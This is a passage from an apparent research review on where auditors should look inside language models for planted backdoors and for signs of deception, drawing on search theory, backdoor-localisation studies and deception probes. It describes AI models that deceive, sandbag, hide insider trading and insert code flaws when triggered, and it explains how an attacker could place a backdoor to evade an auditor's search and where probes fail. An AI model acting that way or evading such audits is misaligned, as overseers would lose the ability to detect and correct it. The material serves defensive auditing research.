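The rule saves searching on average if it is right more than 25% of the time, because the favoured layers are a quarter of the model. Suppose the 80% came from ten earlier models, eight of which had the behaviour in the favoured layers. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 44% to 97%, but even the bottom of that range is well above 25%. The larger uncertainty is whether the suspect model resembles those ten.

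A wrong rule does far more damage when the number of inspections is limited. If the behaviour is always outside the favoured layers, the rule adds only four inspections on average for an auditor who can search until they find it, but an auditor who stops after eight inspections never will.

If inspections can miss the behaviour, the search stays in the favoured layers for longer. Suppose each inspection of the right layer has an independent 70% chance of finding the behaviour. The chance that the behaviour is in a given favoured layer and that two inspections have missed it is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9%, which is still higher than the 0.83% chance that it is in a given layer outside the favoured set. Under Blackwell's order, the auditor would therefore inspect each of the eight favoured layers three times, using 24 inspections, before trying any other layer.

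### When the probabilities are wrong

Hong distinguishes the subjective detection probability, which is the chance of success according to the searcher's prior, from the true detection probability, which is the chance given where the object actually is. Hong shows that the plan with the highest subjective probability can have a lower true probability than another plan throughout the search. In the 32-layer example, the auditor's 80% is subjective. For any particular model, the true probability that eight perfect inspections of the favoured layers will find the behaviour is either 0 or 1.

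Hong also proves that the true detection probability approaches 1 as the search time increases. This helps an auditor with plenty of time, but only if the prior gives the true site a nonzero probability. An auditor who uses a location rule to exclude sites completely will miss any behaviour hidden there, however long the search runs.

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, involved a bad prior and an overestimated detection probability. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how oceanographers used estimates of the currents to draw a rectangle they believed had a 95% chance of containing the wreck. Teams searched it in 2010 and found nothing. Stone and colleagues then combined three crash scenarios, weighted 35%, 35% and 30%, into a probability map and updated it for four unsuccessful searches.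 Searchers using the map in 2011 found the wreck after a week.

Ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons in 2009 had probably searched the right area, but the beacons had failed. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that if the analysts had treated this area as cleared, they would not have found the wreck. In the updating formula, a detection probability of 1 reduces a site's probability to zero after one failed search, and no number of failed searches elsewhere can raise it again. An auditor makes the same mistake by ruling out a layer because one probe found nothing there.

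### If someone chooses the site to evade the rule

So far we have assumed that the behaviour's location does not depend on where the auditor plans to look. But someone planting a backdoor has some control over where it goes, for instance by training only certain layers, and may know which layers auditors favour. An attacker who knew this would avoid the eight favoured layers, and an auditor who inspected only those would always miss the backdoor.

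This is a hide-and-seek game, a type of problem that *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) traces to John von Neumann in 1953. If there are *n* sites, all equally easy to search, and the auditor has *k* looks, the best guaranteed detection rate is *k/n*, which the auditor achieves by choosing *k* sites at random. Each site then has a *k/n* chance of inspection, so it doesn't matter where the attacker hides the behaviour, even if they know the method. The attacker can also choose a site at random, which prevents the auditor from doing better. With 32 layers and 8 looks, the guarantee is 25%, the same as with no location rule.

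When some sites are harder to search than others, the auditor should inspect them more often. Gal and Casas (2014), in *Succession of hide-seek and pursuit-evasion at heterogeneous locations*, worked this out for a predator that can check a fixed number of places for prey, where the prey's chance of escape depends on the place. In the auditor's case, each site needs an inspection probability proportional to 1/*d_i*:

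chance of inspecting site i = k × (1/d_i) ÷ (sum of 1/d_j over all sites)

Multiplying this by *d_i* gives the same detection rate for every site, *k* ÷ (sum of 1/*d_j*), so the attacker can't lower the chance of detection by choosing a different site. With one look and three sites whose detection probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the auditor should inspect them 18%, 27% and 55% of the time. The guaranteed detection rate is 16%.

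When an attacker chooses where to hide the behaviour, a low detection probability at a site is a reason to search there more often, because the attacker would otherwise hide the behaviour there. This reverses the earlier advice to leave such sites until later, which applies when nobody is choosing the site.

The formula stops working when it gives an inspection probability above 1. The attacker then uses the hardest site, a solution Alpern and Lee (2018) set out in *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit*. With two looks in the three-site example, the auditor must always inspect the hardest site, and the guaranteed rate is 30%. More looks of the same quality cannot raise that rate, so the auditor would need a better way of inspecting that site.

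Most auditors won't know whether they face an informed attacker, so they may want to divide their looks between groups of layers. The table shows some ways to divide eight looks in the 32-layer example, with the auditor choosing layers at random within each group.

| Looks in the favoured 8 layers | Looks in the other 24 | Found if the rule holds | Found if an attacker evades it |
|---|---|---|---|
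| 8 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 6 | 2 | 62% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 43% | 17% |
| 2 | 6 | 25% | 25% |

In the second row, for example, the figures are 0.8 × 6/8 + 0.2 × 2/24 = 62% if the rule holds, and 2/24 = 8% if the behaviour is always outside the favoured layers.

Moving one look outside the favoured layers lowers the chance of finding the behaviour by about 9 percentage points if the rule holds and raises it by about 4 if an attacker evades the rule. An auditor who cared only about the average chance of success would keep all eight looks inside unless evasion was more than about 69% likely. But putting some looks outside leaves an attacker no completely safe place to hide a behaviour, and gives auditors a chance to notice, over many audits, that behaviours are turning up outside the favoured layers.

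Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024), in *Search Games with Predictions*, study the same trade-off for a searcher who continues until they find the object and has a hint that may be wrong. For the 32-layer example, their result is

8 × (average if the hint is right) + 24 × (worst-case average) = 528

No strategy can do better than this line. Searching the favoured layers first takes an average of 4.5 inspections if the hint is right and 20.5 in the worst case. Tossing a coin to decide which group to search first takes an average of 16.5 in both cases. Each inspection the auditor saves in the worst case adds three when the hint is right, which is not worthwhile when the worst case is only four inspections above 16.5. Hedging is therefore much more useful to an auditor with a small fixed budget than to one who will eventually search every layer.

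### False alarms and clean results

A location rule can also reduce the number of false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of attention heads uninvolved in the hidden behaviour, running it on all 5,120 heads in Llama 3.3 70B will produce about 51 false alarms on average. Running it on a tenth as many heads will produce about 5.

Suppose one head carries the behaviour and the test catches it 90% of the time. Without a location rule, fewer than 2% of flagged heads will be the right one. If the rule selects a tenth of the heads and has an 80% chance of including the right one, that share rises to about 12%. This could save a lot of work if someone has to investigate every flagged head. The auditor could instead test every head with a stricter threshold, but cutting false alarms tenfold this way would usually mean missing more real cases. Searching more widely can therefore make results worse.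 The section on weight changes includes a measured example with layers.

The calculations so far assume that the model has a hidden behaviour, but an auditor does not know this. Suppose they begin with a 50% belief that it does, inspect the eight favoured layers perfectly, and find nothing. If the rule is right, their belief should fall to 17%. Finding nothing in eight randomly chosen layers would reduce it only to 43%. But if the true share in the favoured layers is 25%, their belief should be 43% after either search. An auditor who trusts a bad rule will therefore be too confident that the model is safe, as well as less likely to find the behaviour.

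Whether to continue after the clean search above depends on what a discovery is worth. Ross shows that a searcher who gains *R* by finding the object should keep searching while any site has *p_i d_i R* greater than *c_i*. Each remaining layer now has a 0.7% chance of containing the behaviour. If finding it is worth 1,000 hours of work, each inspection is worth about 7 hours, so the auditor should continue if an inspection takes 5 hours.

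### What the model leaves out

Because information persists in the residual stream, a behaviour may be readable in several neighbouring layers. If it were readable in four consecutive layers out of 32, wherever they were, an auditor could inspect every fourth layer and be certain of finding it within eight looks. That is better than the 80% from the location rule, and it requires no knowledge of where behaviours tend to form. A rule about depth is therefore most useful when a behaviour is readable in only a few layers.

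Spreading a behaviour across several sites can also make the search harder. If many attention heads each contribute a little to a backdoor, as researchers have found in some models, inspecting any single head may show nothing unusual. Some versions of search theory allow for several hidden objects, including the game that Bahamondes and Dahan study and the version in *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (2017). However, they assume that a searcher can find each object individually, so they do not cover a behaviour that is visible only when the auditor examines several sites together.

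The model also assumes that an auditor who searches the right site hard enough will find the behaviour. But a backdoor may leave no visible trace in the activations until the trigger appears in the input, so the probability of detecting it on ordinary text may be close to zero at every site. The nearest equivalent in the literature is *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, which includes an "unsearchable" location with its own prior probability.

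Suppose there is a 40% chance that the behaviour, if it exists, shows nothing without its trigger. Eight looks at the favoured layers would then find it 48% of the time instead of 80%, and eight random looks would find it 15% of the time instead of 25%. The rule still makes success about three times as likely. But an auditor who initially thought a hidden behaviour was 50% likely, then searched all 32 layers and found nothing, should still think it is 29% likely. Repeating the search on ordinary text would not reduce that figure.

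## Where have planted backdoors been found?

Researchers have located backdoors in only a few models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, and they nearly always knew the trigger before they started looking. The locations range from the first few layers to the last.

### Early MLPs in GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made one of the first attempts to locate a backdoor in a language model. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, to write toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase. They then ablated one part of the model at a time by replacing its output with its average output on text without the trigger. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the model's text was toxic, and they used the average over triggered prompts as the attack success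 rate.

| Layer | Success after ablating attention | Success after ablating the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None ablated | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ablating either part of the first layer made the text incoherent, so those two results are weak evidence about the backdoor. Among the other components, ablating the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 caused the largest falls. Ablating components after layer 8 had no significant effect, so an auditor of this model could have skipped two-thirds of the layers.

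Lamparth and Reuel also studied tiny three-layer models, where ablating any one MLP stopped the backdoor completely. After the first layer, the trigger word's activations formed a separate cluster from those of other words with the same sentiment. They concluded that the early MLPs work together with the trigger's embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer.

The backdoor in GPT-2 Medium was weak even before ablation, and ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together still left a success rate of 0.12. It may also have formed in those layers by chance during training. When Lamparth and Reuel repeated the fine-tuning with the layer 2 MLP frozen, the success rate fell to 0.14. But freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 instead had as large an effect, although they had found nothing important that deep by ablation. They point out that freezing part of the model changes the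 training, so the backdoor may form somewhere else.

### The circuit in Gaperon-8B

Researchers have mapped a backdoor in much more detail in Gaperon-8B, an English-French model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Its developers included the harmless backdoor in its original training data. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model switch from English to French.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced this backdoor with activation patching. They copied activations one at a time from a run on English text with the trigger into a run with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings. They scored each run by the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The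 effect of each part is then

recovery = (score after patching − score with noise) ÷ (score with trigger − score with noise)

A recovery of 100% means that copying this one activation restored the whole switch to French.

The model first has to bring together information about the trigger's nine tokens. This information starts out at nine different positions, but the model predicts the next word from the last position only. Patching the residual stream at the last position had almost no effect at layer 3, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 must therefore move the information to the last position. Many heads contribute to this. Kulumba and colleagues tested all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 and found that none recovered more than about 3%, while the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%.

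These heads appear to assemble each word from its tokens before combining the words. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five possible reorderings of its three words, and about 70% of the time when the order was reversed. When the nine tokens were shuffled across words, the model favoured French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger, and the effect of every head fell to about zero.

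From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last position, and hardly any part of the model adds to it. The main exception is the attention in layer 17, which recovered 22% on average, but this varied widely between prompts, and follow-up tests did not establish what that layer does. Corrupting the last position at any single layer removed the switch to French, so the signal is necessary throughout.

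Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, they classified the text as English through most of the middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the end. The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one the model normally uses for French. But they caution that the natural French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, which leaves no stable direction for comparison. The safer conclusion is that a probe for French misses this signal even while the signal controls the output.

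The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French words, with a recovery of about 62%. This figure measures how much of the final push towards French the MLP writes, not how much of the backdoor the last layer contains, because the MLP's output in the triggered run also reflects everything that earlier layers did with the trigger. For the same reason, the recoveries of different parts need not add up to 100%.

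Removing the trigger with noise made the model produce gibberish or fragments of code in six of ten test cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. The overall pattern held, and most recoveries changed by no more than about three percentage points. But the recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, so the apparent start of the assembly stage depends partly on how the researcher removes the trigger.

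These findings all concern one trigger in one model. The model has a second trigger, for German, but the results for it were too noisy to interpret, probably because the training data contained so little German.

### Do triggers use ordinary language heads?

If backdoors reused the parts of a model that normally do the same job, an auditor could look for a language-switching backdoor among the heads that normally control language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The researchers compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length and ranked the attention heads by patching effect. They then ranked the heads again without any trigger, by comparing prompts in French or another language with the same prompts in English.

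Between three and six of the top ten trigger heads were also among the top ten language heads. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, so the overlap is far too large to be a coincidence. But an auditor who examined only the top ten language heads would still have missed four to seven of the top ten trigger heads.

In the 8B model, the clearest shared heads for French were one in layer 27 and two in layer 30, well after the heads that assemble the trigger, in layers 3 to 7. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through all three models, so the late heads presumably help choose the output language. This is hard to reconcile with the later study, which found that almost nothing between layers 8 and 30 added to the signal. The two teams used different controls and different measures of the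 output, which may explain the conflict, but neither tested this.

Ablating the shared heads made the models noticeably worse at predicting German text, with and without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training. The evidence that the French trigger depends on the shared heads comes only from patching.

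Sparse autoencoder results from *LLM Forensics*, which studied the same family of models, show that the choice of layer matters even within the residual stream. Artificially activating one feature at layer 15 made the 8B model continue 95% of English prompts in French without the trigger. The highest share at layer 26 was 28%. Turning off the selected features lowered the share of triggered prompts that switched to French by up to 79 percentage points at layer 15, compared with 6 points at layer 26.

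An auditor could therefore control the French backdoor from the middle of the network, where ordinary language probes detect little sign of it. But the researchers needed examples containing the trigger to choose the right features. The German backdoor was also much harder to control. In autoencoders trained on the models' usual mixture of data, the best features at layer 15 detected the French and German triggers equally well, but activating the German features switched at most 7% of prompts to German.

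### Removing the most important heads

In *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), Yu, Zhou and colleagues planted three backdoors in each of two widely used chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and looked for backdoor heads. One backdoor made the model mislabel news stories, another made it refuse every request, and the third made it comply with harmful requests.

They averaged each head's output over triggered inputs, copied that average into a run on an ordinary input, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output became. They then set the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered inputs. Their main result is that removing about 3% of heads can cut the attack success rate by over 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the 2026 conference version by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, repeats this figure. The full results, with 32 heads removed, are much less consistent.

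| Model | Backdoor | Success before | Success after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Mislabelled news | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmful compliance | 76% | 4% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mislabelled news | 92% | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 79% | 54% | 31% |

The fall exceeds 90% in only two of the six cases, and the average is 54%. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen, removing 32 heads worked less well than removing 16. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the result as inconsistent, and points out that Yu and colleagues did not measure whether removing the heads damaged the model in other ways. Removing heads could cause such damage if backdoors share them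 with normal functions, as they partly do in Gaperon.

Yu and colleagues then summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a single vector. In Llama 2, adding this vector to the residual stream at layer 5 made the model comply with 85% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Subtracting it at layer 16 cut the success rate on triggered requests from 76% to 0.4%. It had almost no effect after layer 27, although one of the most influential heads for the refusal backdoor was in layer 30. The best layer for controlling a backdoor can therefore be far from a head that contributes strongly to it.

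The same researchers trained probes to distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones, and the probes were 90% to 100% accurate from layer 1 onwards. This doesn't necessarily make every layer a good place to look for the backdoor. Even a clean model would probably represent an odd word in the prompt such as "SUDO", one of the triggers, so high accuracy in an early layer may only reflect the word's presence.

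### Heads with abnormal attention

Other researchers have looked throughout the model for attention heads that behave strangely. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes "attention focus drifting", in which a trigger draws a head's attention away from the words it would normally attend to. In one example, a head's attention moved from "brilliant" to the trigger word "entirely".

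Drifting is less noticeable when the trigger is a whole sentence, because the attention spreads over more words. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how similar the attention patterns of different heads were. They planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama 2 and scored pairs of heads on a scale where 1 means identical. On ordinary inputs, the most similar 1% of pairs scored above a threshold of 0.89 to 0.93, depending on the backdoor. On triggered inputs, that threshold rose to between 0.97 and 0.995. Jin and colleagues suggest that many heads attend to the trigger at once because it is such a simple cue, whereas different heads attend to different things in ordinary text.

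Some harmless heads are also very similar, so Jin and colleagues combine this measure with an estimate of how much each head affects the output. Retraining the suspicious heads to behave more like the safe ones substantially reduced attack success. This is reasonable evidence that the suspicious heads matter, but the method also fine-tunes the other heads, so the reduction may not be due to the suspicious ones alone.

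*When Backdoors Speak* (2024) reports a related pattern in models that had to explain their own answers. On 100 poisoned inputs, the models attended less to the prompt and more to the words they had just written than they did on 100 clean inputs. The examples show four heads in the last layer. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor depended on this attention pattern.

An auditor can use these patterns to recognise a suspicious head once the model is processing a triggered input, but not to choose which layer to search. Jin and colleagues therefore propose monitoring each input as it arrives, which could catch a backdoor in use but would not find one that nobody has triggered.

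### Features shared by different backdoors

Different backdoors might also share features, even if they do not share a layer. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder features of clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors, it listed the ten features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

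These five features were then tested on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and by 79% for one that made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country. Amplifying a different feature produced those two behaviours on 89% and 78% of prompts with no trigger.

The second result could be useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, because a feature can be amplified without it. The auditor would also have to amplify the feature in a clean model, since strong enough amplification might produce unsafe advice there too. The features come from one autoencoder, so an auditor would have to find their equivalents in any other model.

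Detection worked less well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor, then used it to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones for other backdoors. The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 in Gemma 3 12B.

The sharing also has limits. The researchers planted six of the seven backdoors with the same fine-tuning method. They planted the seventh by editing the weights directly, and the best of the five shared features reduced its attack success by only 42%. They also tried an "inductive" backdoor, in which the model generalises from its training examples to prompts of a different kind. This model had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions dated that year. The five shared features had little effect on this behaviour. Only two features controlled it reliably, and both were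 specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

The study provides little evidence about which layer is best, because the public autoencoders for Qwen3-8B cover only layers 9, 18 and 27. A stronger shared feature could exist in any of the other 33 layers.

### Training can move a backdoor

A backdoor's location can change even within one model. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Current year 2024". To find the layers it depended on, they made one attention head at a time spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. This weakened the backdoor most in layer 18 of 28, where changing a single head reduced attack success by about 40% on average.

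As part of a defence, they then trained two more backdoors into the model. This moved the critical layer for the original trigger from layer 18 (64% of the model's depth) to layer 4 (14%), where flattening one head reduced attack success by 94% on average. An auditor relying on the earlier result would have searched in the wrong place.

After the extra training, the original trigger produced the new backdoors' response instead of its own, and layer 4 was also the critical layer for the new backdoors. The trigger may therefore have started to activate the new mechanism, rather than the old mechanism having moved. Either way, a map of the model made before the extra training no longer shows an auditor which layer matters.

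Lin and colleagues found a similar change in a second model, whose backdoor came from reinforcement learning on human preferences. Before the extra training, flattening a head in layer 5 or layer 11 reduced attack success by 97%. Afterwards, the reduction was about 20% for both layers, but it had risen from 19% to 96% for layer 7 and from 28% to 93% for layer 4.

Masiak and colleagues show more directly that a backdoor's position depends on training. In three models of about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original ones unchanged. They placed the adapters in one layer about three-quarters of the way through the model, in a band of nine layers, or in every layer. The backdoor formed in every arrangement, so whoever trains the model can confine it to a single layer or allow it to spread.

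The type of adapter affected how concentrated the backdoor was. Masiak and colleagues designed one that uses only a few of its internal units for each token. Removing a small set of these units stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts, and the set was up to ten times smaller than with a standard adapter. In standard adapters, the backdoor involved half or more of the units, and removing them was no more precise than removing a random set of the same size. These experiments locate what training added to the model, but they do not show which of the original heads and MLPs the backdoor also uses.

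Jin and colleagues describe a defence that resets a model's higher layers on the assumption that poisoned weights concentrate there. The defence is ineffective against attacks that place the backdoor in the lower layers.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the sites that each study identified and the evidence that the backdoor depends on them.

| Study | Model | Site | Causal test |
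|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium | MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 of 24 | Ablating one cut success from 0.29 to 0.13–0.19 |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon 1B, 8B and 24B | Trigger forms at 7.5–25% depth; some later heads shared with ordinary language | Patching; ablation had a clear effect for German but not for French in the larger models |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon-8B | Heads in layers 3–7, then the last position, then the MLP in layer 31 | Patching recovered up to 3% per head and 62% for the MLP |
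| *LLM Forensics* | Gaperon-8B | Residual-stream features at layer 15 | Switching them off cut success by up to 79 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 32 attention heads | Ablating them cut success by 9–95% |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and others | Heads with nearly identical attention | Retraining reduced success, but did not isolate these heads |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Five residual-stream features | Suppressing the best one cut success by 42–100%, except for one password backdoor |
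| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 18, then layer 4 | Flattening one head cut success by about 40%, then 94% |
| Masiak and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | Wherever the adapters were | Removing the units stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of prompts |

Much of the disagreement arises because a backdoor has to recognise the trigger, carry that information forward and change the output, and these steps can take place in different parts of the model. In Gaperon-8B they take place in layers 3 to 7, in the residual stream of the middle layers, and in layer 31, respectively. Researchers could therefore report different locations for the same backdoor and all be right. The other results can be interpreted in the same way, since the early MLPs in GPT-2 probably help to recognise the trigger and the head in layer 30 of Llama 2 probably helps to produce the refusal. However,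 only the Gaperon studies traced a backdoor from beginning to end, so this interpretation is plausible but not established.

The causal tests also measure different things. In Gaperon-8B, copying a single head into a run without the trigger never recovered more than about 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, flattening one head in a triggered run cut attack success by 40% or more. This doesn't necessarily mean that the Qwen backdoor was more concentrated, because if a backdoor needed ten heads working together, each would score low on the copying test and high on the flattening test.

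An earlier study compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found unusual attention in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison doesn't separate the backdoor's own circuit from the other changes that the poisoned training caused.

Training method probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Gaperon's backdoor was in its original training data, while most of the others came from fine-tuning. But the models also differ in architecture, trigger and behaviour, so the table cannot show how much each factor contributes. The type of trigger may matter too. Most of these studies used fixed words or phrases, which a model can recognise as soon as it has combined a few tokens. A model probably cannot recognise a trigger that depends on meaning, such as the obsessive praise of Harry Potter in an earlier example, until it has identified what the text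 is about. If so, recognition would come later, but none of these studies mapped such a trigger.

These results are too few and too varied to supply a figure like the 80% in the 32-layer example. The three Gaperon models belong to one family and have the same kind of trigger, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated models would be. They still give some support for looking in the first quarter of the layers for the parts that assemble a fixed phrase. GPT-2 Medium also fits that range, but the critical layer of the original Qwen2.5-7B backdoor is at 64% depth.

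The residual stream near the middle of the model is a better choice for an auditor who wants to detect or control a backdoor without identifying every part of it. The signal in Gaperon-8B stayed there for more than 20 layers, so the exact layer matters less, and interventions at about half depth worked well in both Gaperon-8B and Llama 2. Knowing what to look for is harder, since a probe for French missed a signal that was about to produce French. Every successful intervention in the middle layers used features or directions that researchers had found by running the model with a known trigger.

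## Where do signs of deception and sandbagging appear?

Researchers usually look for deception by training a probe on the residual stream, so they mainly have to decide which layer to read. Layers from the middle of the model onwards have worked well in most experiments, and the exact choice has mattered less than the examples used to train the probe. But in one experiment, a probe missed the harmful behaviour at every layer reported. In a study of sandbagging, knowing the right layers was not enough to find the attention heads involved.

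### How researchers choose a layer

Researchers typically train one probe per layer, score each on labelled examples held out from training (the validation data), and keep the best. They then measure how well the chosen probe works on a third set of examples, the test data. If they also use the test data to choose the layer, the reported score will be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

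Suppose probes at all 80 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.80. With 100 honest and 100 deceptive test responses, each measured score has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 80 scores would average about 0.87. Neighbouring layers carry similar information, so their errors are correlated and the highest score would overstate the true AUROC by less than this. The layer with that score would still have come first by chance, which makes it a poor basis for a rule about where to look.

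An auditor also has no labelled examples of the suspect model's hidden behaviour, so they must choose the layer using examples of another kind of deception or from another model, and hope that the choice carries over.

### Defection probes

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced "defection probes", which predict whether a model is about to switch to a dangerous hidden behaviour. They tested the probes on sleeper agents, models with backdoors that imitate an AI system waiting until deployment to misbehave. The main model, comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

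The simplest probe needed only two training examples:

1. Run the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes", and record the middle layer's activations at the last token.
2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction.
3. For each new prompt, measure how far the activations at its last token point in that direction. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave.

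This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, and probes based on similar questions also scored above 0.99. Its training examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, and it used only the prompt, before the model had written anything. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours, such as insulting the user.

The researchers compared layers by measuring how far apart the 2023 and 2024 coding prompts were, relative to the variation within each group. The early layers did not separate the two groups. The separation was clearest about 45% of the way through the model, then gradually weakened but remained visible over a wide range of layers. Prompts unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in either year, separated very little by year at any depth. This suggests that the middle layers represent whether the model will misbehave, not just which year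 the prompt mentions.

An auditor of a similar model could therefore choose almost any layer near the middle. But Anthropic warn that the signal may be so strong only because of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have the signal. They also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Picking the best direction on the test data inflated that score, but it still suggests that the signal was unusually easy to find.

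The high scores also depend on test prompts that contain the trigger. Like the attention-head monitoring in the previous section, the method is therefore better suited to watching a model in use than to searching it beforehand.

### Different kinds of deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied an ordinary chat model, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than sleeper agents. They tested probes on situations where the model behaved deceptively, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

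One way they trained these probes was to give the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and have the probe learn to tell the two apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how well this method carries over to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would respond to the intention to deceive rather than to whether the statement was true.

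With the original instructions, the average AUROC over ten test sets was 0.689. On a sandbagging test set, the AUROC was 0.518, close to chance, although the method had scored at least 0.96 on sandbagging in Llama. On a test set from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the AUROC was 0.374, so the method usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The model, its responses and the layer all differed from the earlier study, so these results don't show which of them caused the decline.

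Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, factual statements, tokens and layers to find out which factor affects a probe most. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
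| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In Gemma, the researchers compared layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, about 48%, 60% and 74% of the way through the model. Within that range, a poor choice of instructions reduced accuracy much more than a poor choice of layer. However, the share of variation a factor explains depends on how widely the researchers vary it, so this comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy an auditor would lose by reading a very early or very late layer.

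Another result suggests that the layer was not the main problem. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test set and evaluated it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Layer 20 therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses, but the general probe used the wrong direction within it. The probes trained on individual test sets may have benefited from incidental differences between honest and deceptive responses, such as wording, so their scores are probably an upper limit on what an auditor could achieve.

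Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The instructions for lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK test set from 0.374 to 0.697, and those for concealment raised it on the sandbagging set from 0.518 to 0.657.

The average gain depended on how the probe was chosen. A single probe chosen on separate validation data improved the average by 0.032. Picking the best probe for each test set after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. Part of the difference is luck from choosing on the test data, but part is real, because different probes work best for different kinds of deception. When the researchers split each test set in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

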